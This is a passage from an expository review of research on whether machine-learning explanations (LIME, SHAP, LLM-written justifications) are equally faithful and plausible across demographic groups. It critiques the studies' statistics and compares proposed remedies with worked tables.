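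Chatbots usually justify a decision in prose instead of scoring each feature. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared such justifications from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. It used 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each model received two versions of every scenario that differed only in the person's demographic group, which made 400 pairs across the five models. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it, so the models were not explaining their own decisions.

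The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average (median 13.5) and by about two school grades in reading difficulty. Veldanda scored them on eight measures, including sentiment and hedging, and found significant disparities on all eight (p < 10⁻⁶²).

Those p-values aren't evidence of bias. Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair is greater than zero, which has the same flaw as the test of fidelity shortfalls. Prompts with different names rarely produce identical text, and this test returns a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ for any 400 positive numbers. The effect sizes aren't evidence of bias either. They are the average absolute difference divided by its standard deviation, and they range from 0.46 to 0.86, but normally distributed noise alone would give about 1.3. The study needed pairs of names from the same group, to show how much the text changes when the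 group stays the same.

The signed differences are more useful, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave about one more distinct reason. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.6 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Veldanda reports 25 such comparisons and found four significant, compared with about one expected by chance.

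The average difference in explanation length was 74 words for Qwen3 and 12.6 for LLaMA. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This might be an artefact, because Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens and deleted Qwen3's intermediate reasoning before scoring them. Some of the very short explanations may be cases where the reasoning used up the limit.

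Veldanda also proposes a proxy for faithfulness. The same model justifies the opposite decision for the same person, and software converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The proxy is then:

proxy = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

A value near zero means the model writes much the same explanation whichever decision the explanation is justifying. That is a warning sign, because reasons that fit both a rejection and an approval don't explain either. The average difference between paired people was 0.126, and it reached 0.503 for GPT-OSS on legal judgments.

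The proxy can't show whether the reasons are true. A model could score high by making up two different explanations. It could also score low with true reasons, because "her debts are too high" and "her debts are low enough" concern the same subject and may have similar embeddings. Veldanda calls the proxy a heuristic and treats its results as exploratory. Lakkaraju described to AI2050 a check that comes closer to measuring faithfulness, in which researchers change the features a model cites and see whether its answer changes. But that check requires a model that makes the decision itself, and in this study the decision was given in the prompt.

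## Experiments on causes and remedies

Four of the five researchers who ran the 2022 audit had already described one way unequal explanations can arise. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) built a model that approves members of group 0 when a certain feature is above 6 and members of group 1 when it is above 5. Group 0 made up 27% of the population. LIME drew a single boundary for both groups, close to the majority's boundary of 5.

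If the feature takes every value from 0 to 10 equally often in both groups, a boundary at 5 is wrong for the 10% of group 0 whose values are between 5 and 6, and for nobody in group 1.

| Surrogate's boundary | Wrong in group 0 (27%) | Wrong in group 1 (73%) | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 5.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 7.3% |

The boundary at 5 has the highest average fidelity of any single boundary, and all of its errors are for members of the minority. If the groups were the same size, every boundary between 5 and 6 would be wrong for 5% of people overall. Dai and colleagues expect LIME to place the boundary near 5.5 in that case, where it would be wrong for 5% of each group.

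The example depends on the surrogate leaving out group membership, which the model receives as an input. A linear formula that included it could reproduce both boundaries by approving whenever the feature plus the group number (0 or 1) is above 6. The 2021 paper acknowledges that LIME's preference for short linear formulas may be the cause and suggests a shallow decision tree instead, though adding a term for group membership to the linear formula would be enough here.

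Balagopalan and colleagues found a related pattern in real data, where LIME and SHAP had larger fidelity gaps when they used fewer features. This held for both the intensive care and income data. The models in that audit never received group membership, so the surrogates were dropping other features, some of which probably helped to distinguish the groups. The pattern was less regular for global surrogates. People usually want short explanations, so the gaps in the main audit, where LIME used every feature, may be smaller than the ones users would encounter.

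LIME's gaps also depended on how far from the case it scattered its altered copies. The gaps were small when the copies stayed very close and when most of them landed far away. In the second situation, the surrogate reproduced almost every prediction because LIME gives distant copies so little weight. As with SHAP's gap of zero, this doesn't show that the scores are correct.

### Simulating four data problems

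In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Vishwali Mhasawade and three colleagues tested possible causes more directly. They generated 20,000 artificial cases, trained a neural network and a logistic regression on them, and explained the predictions with LIME. They introduced four data problems one at a time and varied how severe each was. For three of the problems, they compared models that received group membership with models that didn't. These were the neural network's fidelity gaps, in percentage points, when each problem was at its worst:

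| Problem | Network with group membership | Network without it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 5.9 | 27.6 |
| Training data overlaps only 20% of one group's range | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| One group makes up only 5% of the training data | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The fourth problem was a missing variable. Withholding a feature that strongly affected the outcome from the network produced a gap of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 when the network had it. Logistic regression never had a gap above 2.2 points.

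In the worst version of the first problem, raising the feature by one unit adds 0.5 to the score of someone in the advantaged group and subtracts 1.5 from the score of someone in the disadvantaged group. A network that isn't given group membership can still infer most people's group, because the feature tends to be higher in the advantaged group. It can therefore learn both rules, but LIME has to summarize them in one linear formula with no term for group. This is much like the 2021 example and probably explains why adding group membership reduced the gap so much.

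Some of the 27.6 points may have another cause. If the published formulas give the noise as a standard deviation, most of the disadvantaged group's scores fall between about −0.5 and 0.1, close to the cut-off of 0. The other group's scores run from about −1.2 to 1.5, so a small error in the surrogate will flip many more answers in the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group's scores were more spread out in the milder version, so the simulation changed two things at once.

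Group membership had the opposite effect when the training data lacked part of one group's range. Both groups followed the same outcome rule in that test, so a correct model would ignore group membership. But the missing cases had low values of the feature, which usually lead to positive outcomes. The remaining data therefore made positive outcomes look less likely for the disadvantaged group than they were, and a network given group membership as an input could learn a false rule. The gap was considerably smaller once the overlap reached about 60%.

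Unequal group sizes had very little effect in the simulation, but in the 2021 example they determine the group for which LIME fails. The results are compatible because the sample-size test used the same outcome rule for both groups, and a majority can pull a surrogate away from the minority's boundary only if the two boundaries differ. Mhasawade's team didn't test unequal group sizes together with different outcome rules, the situation in which the 2021 example suggests explanations would be worst for a minority.

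Results from Balagopalan and colleagues also suggest that training on equal numbers from each group does not reliably fix unequal explanation quality. When they trained the network on equal numbers of men and women from the income data, LIME's gap between the sexes was 19.1 points, compared with 20.6 before. On the bar exam data, training on equal numbers from each racial group reduced the worst-served group's shortfall from 21.4 to 12.6 points with LIME, but increased it from 11.5 to 17.4 with a decision tree.

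Mhasawade's team repeated their tests on the income data, and several of the patterns reversed. Men and women in this data differ in how working hours relate to income, so the simulation suggested that a network given people's sex would have a smaller gap. Its gap was larger, at 7.8 points compared with 6.7 for a network without that information. Withholding nationality reduced the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, although withholding a relevant variable had increased it in the simulation. The simulations are good evidence that these problems can cause fidelity gaps, but they don't show which ones caused the gaps in the audits.

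### Changing the explanation method

The 2021 workshop paper also proposed a remedy, which adds a fairness penalty to the quantity LIME minimizes when it chooses a simple formula g to imitate the model f near a case x:

ordinary LIME: minimize L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with the penalty: minimize L(f, g, πₓ) + λ₁Ω(g) + λ₂ψ(f, g)

L is the imitation error on the altered copies, πₓ gives more weight to copies near x, and Ω is the formula's complexity. The new term ψ is the absolute difference between the model's demographic parity gap and the surrogate's. The two λ values set how much complexity and unfairness count.

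This penalty targets the surrogate's parity gap, not its fidelity in each group. In the earlier example, the model approves 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a gap of 10 points. A surrogate with a single boundary approves the same share of both groups wherever the boundary is, so it shows no gap. The penalty would be 10 points whether the boundary is at 5 or 5.5, and LIME could reduce it only by using group membership or something correlated with it. That would be a real improvement, but a surrogate could incur no penalty and still imitate the model less well for one group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as the parity theorem implies.

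Dai and colleagues tried the penalty on a neural network trained on COMPAS. They called the results promising, but offered the method mainly as "a provocation to start the conversation". They measured only the mismatch that the penalty minimizes, so the results don't show whether fidelity rose or fell for either group.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no group labels, which is useful because LIME's artificial copies don't belong to any group. The method, Just Train Twice, fits LIME's linear formula once and finds the copies for which the formula's output differs from the model's. It then gives those copies more weight and fits the formula again.

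With neural networks, Just Train Twice reduced the gap on the income, bar exam and intensive care data, but not on the recidivism data. Only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The team measured success by AUROC, and the gap between the sexes in the income data fell from 3 points to between one and two. The original gap was 20.6 points when measured by agreement with the model, so the experiment addressed a much smaller disparity than the most prominent one in the audit. The method had little effect with logistic regression, where the gaps were already small. Average fidelity did not change significantly, so the method does not seem to make explanations less faithful overall.

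For decision tree surrogates, the team tried rebalancing the training data by duplicating randomly chosen members of the smaller groups until every group was the same size. This did not help on most datasets, and with logistic regression on the intensive care data it made the gap substantially larger. Rebalancing can shift a compromise, for example by moving the 2021 boundary from 5 towards 5.5, but it doesn't give the surrogate the information it would need to avoid compromising.

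### Changing the model

A developer can also retrain the model in the hope that a fairer model will be equally easy to explain for every group. Balagopalan and colleagues used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict people's group from the model's predictions and the true outcomes. It trains the model to predict well while making the second network's predictions inaccurate. On the bar exam data, this reduced the model's parity gap from 14 to 9 points and the decision tree's fidelity gap from 7.4 to 0.8.

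That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The team balanced passes and fails when training the original network, but not when training the debiased one. An ordinary network trained without balancing had a fidelity gap of 3.9 points, so the fair comparison is between 3.9 and 0.8.

The debiased model was also much worse at ranking students by their chance of passing, with an AUROC of 62.4% compared with 82.9% for the original, although the difference in balancing may account for part of the drop. When the team reduced the parity gap to nearly 1 point, the model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. A surrogate can easily imitate a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, but explanations of such a model are of little use.

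On the intensive care data, debiasing did not make the model less accurate, but it also achieved less. The tree's fidelity gap fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, while its AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

The team then tried removing information about sex from the intensive care data by keeping only ten features that reveal almost nothing about it. The fidelity gaps of the global surrogates fell to 0.6 points or less. But the model now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would have agreed with the model about 97% of the time. AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained.

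Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, built explanation quality into the model's training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × [D(H₀, H₁) + D(H₀′, H₁′)]

H₀ and H₁ are the network's internal representations of the two groups, and D is the distance between them. H₀′ and H₁′ are the representations after training has blanked out each person's most important feature. The team measured an explanation's quality by how much accuracy drops when that feature is removed. If the two groups' representations are similar both before and after the removal, accuracy should drop by a similar amount for both groups.

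They reported two disparities between groups. The ratio gap is the difference in the share of each group's members whose explanations rank among the best in the whole dataset. The value gap is the difference in average quality among those top explanations. The table shows both gaps, in percentage points, for an ordinary network and one trained on the new objective.

| Dataset | Ratio gap | Value gap |
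|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German Credit | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| Student grades, Portuguese | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Student grades, mathematics | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

Results varied so much across five runs that most of these changes could be noise. The clearest change is the increase in the ratio gap on German Credit. An older method called Reduction, which constrains only the model's predictions, produced a smaller ratio gap than the new objective on three of the four datasets. The new objective did much more for predictions on German Credit, where the parity gap fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points. AUROC fell from 66.8% to 60.9% on that dataset but rose slightly on the others.

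The quality measure also depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. If a prediction is wrong, blanking out a feature can't make it less accurate, so even a perfect explanation of it scores zero at best. A group with more wrong predictions will tend to have lower scores for that reason alone.

Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, tried to equalize the content of explanations across groups. They averaged the feature scores within each group and trained the model with an extra loss, GroupWise Attribution Divergence, that grows as the averages move apart. This tended to preserve accuracy. Penalizing unfair predictions also tended to bring the average explanations closer together, although their theory doesn't guarantee it, and the two penalties worked better together than separately. A model trained this way might rely on a feature such as debt equally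 in both groups, but the explanation method could still describe its predictions less accurately for one of them.

Another remedy concerns plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches the reasons a person would give. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained models to classify social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Human annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. The team scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well its highest-scoring words matched the marked ones, then compared the average scores for posts about eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people. They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.

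They added two terms to RoBERTa's training loss. One trains the model to predict which words the annotators marked. The other uses an adversary, as in debiasing, to remove information about the targeted group from the model's internal representation. The results below use Integrated Gradients. Macro-F1 measures how well the model classifies posts, averaged over the three classes.

| Training | Plausibility | Gap | Macro-F1 |
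|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.724 |
| With marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.732 |
| With adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.735 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.739 |

The adversary accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, while the marked words mainly raise plausibility for everyone. Macro-F1 falls only when the adversary's weight is high. Doubling the weight reduced the gap further, to 0.024, but lowered macro-F1 to 0.733. These small differences should be read with some caution because the paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For BERT, it reports a gap of 0.08, but the group averages it gives, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11.

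Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. A remedy that makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful could make a model's mistakes harder to catch in every group, as the earlier example of the doctor suggests.

### Equal quality or the best worst case

A bank could close the fidelity gap between groups by adding errors to the majority's explanations, which would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues note that forcing equal performance has tended to leave every group worse off in research on fair predictions, and they suspect that explanations involve a similar trade-off. Where such a trade-off exists, they suggest choosing the surrogate that gives the worst-served group the highest fidelity. They used this rule to choose the settings for Just Train Twice and for rebalancing.

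In the 2021 example, the rule selects a boundary at 5.5. The minority's fidelity rises from 90% to 95%, the majority's falls from 100% to 95%, and the average falls from 97.3% to 95%. Many people would accept worse explanations for most of the population if the minority's explanations were bad enough to cause wrong decisions. A surrogate that used group membership could reach 100% fidelity for both groups.
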